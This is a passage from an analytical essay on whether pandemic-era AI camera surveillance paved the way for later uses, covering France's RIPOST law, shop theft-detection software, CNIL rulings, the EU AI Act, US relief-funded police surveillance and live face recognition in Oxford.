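Until 2026, the authorities could use the software only for particular events. The new law lets them use it in and around buildings and places open to the public that are especially exposed, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that each authorisation can last three months and is renewable for as long as the threat persists. In September 2026 the government had not yet published the list of places.

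La Quadrature du Net, which has campaigned against these cameras for years, calls the approach a strategy of small steps. Its worry about the wording is reasonable, because the authorities had already found such a risk at Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain football matches, and it is much harder to tell when a terrorist threat has ended than when a concert has. Harari had seen the same problem in Israel's state of emergency.

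The extension also attracted less attention than a separate bill might have. RIPOST is a broad law that also toughens penalties for illegal raves and dangerous street riding, and RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) put those measures in its summary when the Constitutional Council approved most of the law on 14 August. CNIL had called for a democratic debate on what should happen to the cameras after the Games, but Parliament debated them as one article among dozens.

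### Shops and workplaces

French supermarkets have installed a lot of software to catch shoplifters, the use Gidari had predicted for distancing video. The best-known supplier, Veesion, analyses customers' movements for signs of theft. According to La Quadrature du Net, both CNIL and the Conseil d'État have found such software illegal, yet shops continue to install it. Paul Midy, a member of parliament, tried to legalise it through an amendment to the RIPOST law, but negotiators from the two houses removed the amendment.

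The link with distancing that Gidari predicted is harder to find. Veesion was founded to detect theft in 2018, before the pandemic, and shops had an obvious reason to buy its product whether or not they had ever measured distances.

CNIL has continued to apply the tests it used during the pandemic. In July 2025 it decided that cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops were neither necessary nor proportionate. The cameras analyse the face of everyone in view, including obvious adults, and the shopkeeper still has to ask for proof of age when in doubt. The same objection applied to many distance monitors in 2020.

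The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban does not cover software that estimates crowd density or the distance between people without identifying anyone, though the GDPR still applies to the images.

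The Act is stricter about workplaces. It classes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, and the makers and users of high-risk systems have duties such as keeping records and ensuring human oversight. A system that sent clips of two workers to the human resources department, as in the Peruvian factory, would probably count as high-risk if used in Europe today, while a street sensor that reported only an hourly count probably would not. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

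This division makes sense for distance monitoring, because the worst risks came from what an employer could do with the results. But it gives little protection against the feeling of being watched in public, which worried CNIL in 2020.

### Have people got used to it?

CNIL's forecast that smart cameras would make people accept surveillance is the hardest to check. In a survey the French evaluation committee commissioned about the Olympic cameras, most people took an interest in the subject and broadly approved of the cameras in principle. They were more worried about safeguards, especially if the authorities extended the system to other users or other situations. Parliament extended it to other situations the following year.

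Approval in the committee's survey does not show that people have become accustomed to AI surveillance. The committee asked its questions several years after the pandemic began, so we cannot tell from the results whether the same people would have answered differently in 2019. People may also accept a camera that detects weapons at a stadium but object to one that measures how close they stand to a friend. Even with a survey repeated since 2019, researchers would have to separate the effect of the pandemic from the effects of terrorism, the Olympics and several years of news about AI.

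Very few people sent the organisations comments or complaints about the Olympic cameras, but this is no better as evidence. The committee found the low number puzzling and judged that the organisations could have informed the public more clearly.

The committee took the risk of habituation seriously. It quoted CNIL's warning from June 2020 when it discussed fears that the trial was a first step towards more intrusive systems. It also cited a principle that CNIL had published in November 2019, before the pandemic, that experiments should not have the purpose or effect of accustoming people to intrusive surveillance.

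### Would it have happened without the pandemic?

Cameras that analyse their own images are more common in 2026 than in 2019. They were already spreading before 2020, so the increase alone is weak evidence of what the pandemic changed.

France could easily have passed much the same law in 2023 without the pandemic. The French evaluation describes several earlier projects. Nice, Marseille, Saint-Étienne and Valenciennes had launched "safe city" programmes. In 2019, CNIL gave SNCF a favourable opinion on a trial of software that followed people without using biometrics. The railway had about 70,000 cameras in its stations and trains and only a few dozen people to watch them. Paris had also won its bid to host the 2024 Olympics in 2017.

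In its history of the trial, the committee covers the city and railway projects and then gives one sentence to the thermal cameras and mask detectors of the pandemic. That is weak evidence that the pandemic rules served as a model for the later law, especially since that law had a different purpose and different limits.

Cannes, which hosted the first trial of Datakalab's mask cameras in April 2020, was also the only town that chose to take part in the Olympic trial. RATP took part in both as well. Running a camera trial during the pandemic may have given their staff experience and made the next one easier to approve. But the suppliers were different, and an organisation keen on new camera technology would be likely to volunteer both times. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could check whether towns that wanted mask cameras in 2020 but did not get them were less interested in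 other kinds later.

The causal link is clearer in the United States, where pandemic relief money funded police surveillance. In March 2021, Congress passed a $1.9 trillion pandemic recovery package. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Two Years In, COVID-19 Relief Money Fueling Rise of Police Surveillance* describes how state and local authorities spent part of it on their police, including on surveillance technology. President Biden encouraged cities to fight crime with some of the $350 billion they and the states had received. This money would not have existed without the pandemic, although some police forces would presumably have bought the equipment from their ordinary budgets. The center campaigns against such purchases, but the funding itself is not in dispute.

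Some police departments received money because of the virus and spent it on cameras or licence-plate readers. Few people in 2020 described this way for pandemic surveillance to last. It did not depend on distance monitors staying in use or on officials reusing health data.

In 2020, LandingAI and many others demonstrated their distance detectors on a video of Cornmarket Street in Oxford. On 19 May 2026, Thames Valley Police set up live face recognition cameras there, for the fourth time in five months, according to Cherwell's *Facial recognition cameras deployed in Oxford* (2026). The two uses of the street may be unconnected. The police cameras compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted or missing people and others of interest to the police. The police put up signs, had officers there to answer questions and said that they immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match.

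For someone walking down the street, having their face scanned is a greater intrusion than a red box around two pedestrians. Police reported a false-match rate of 0.0003% for more than three million faces scanned, or about ten people. Eight of the ten people wrongly matched in 2025 were black.

No one has shown a link between the software that measured distances on Cornmarket Street and the police's use of live face recognition there. The police used their own cameras, a different kind of program and a list of names, and Cherwell's account of the deployment does not mention the pandemic. British police forces had been testing live face recognition since 2016.
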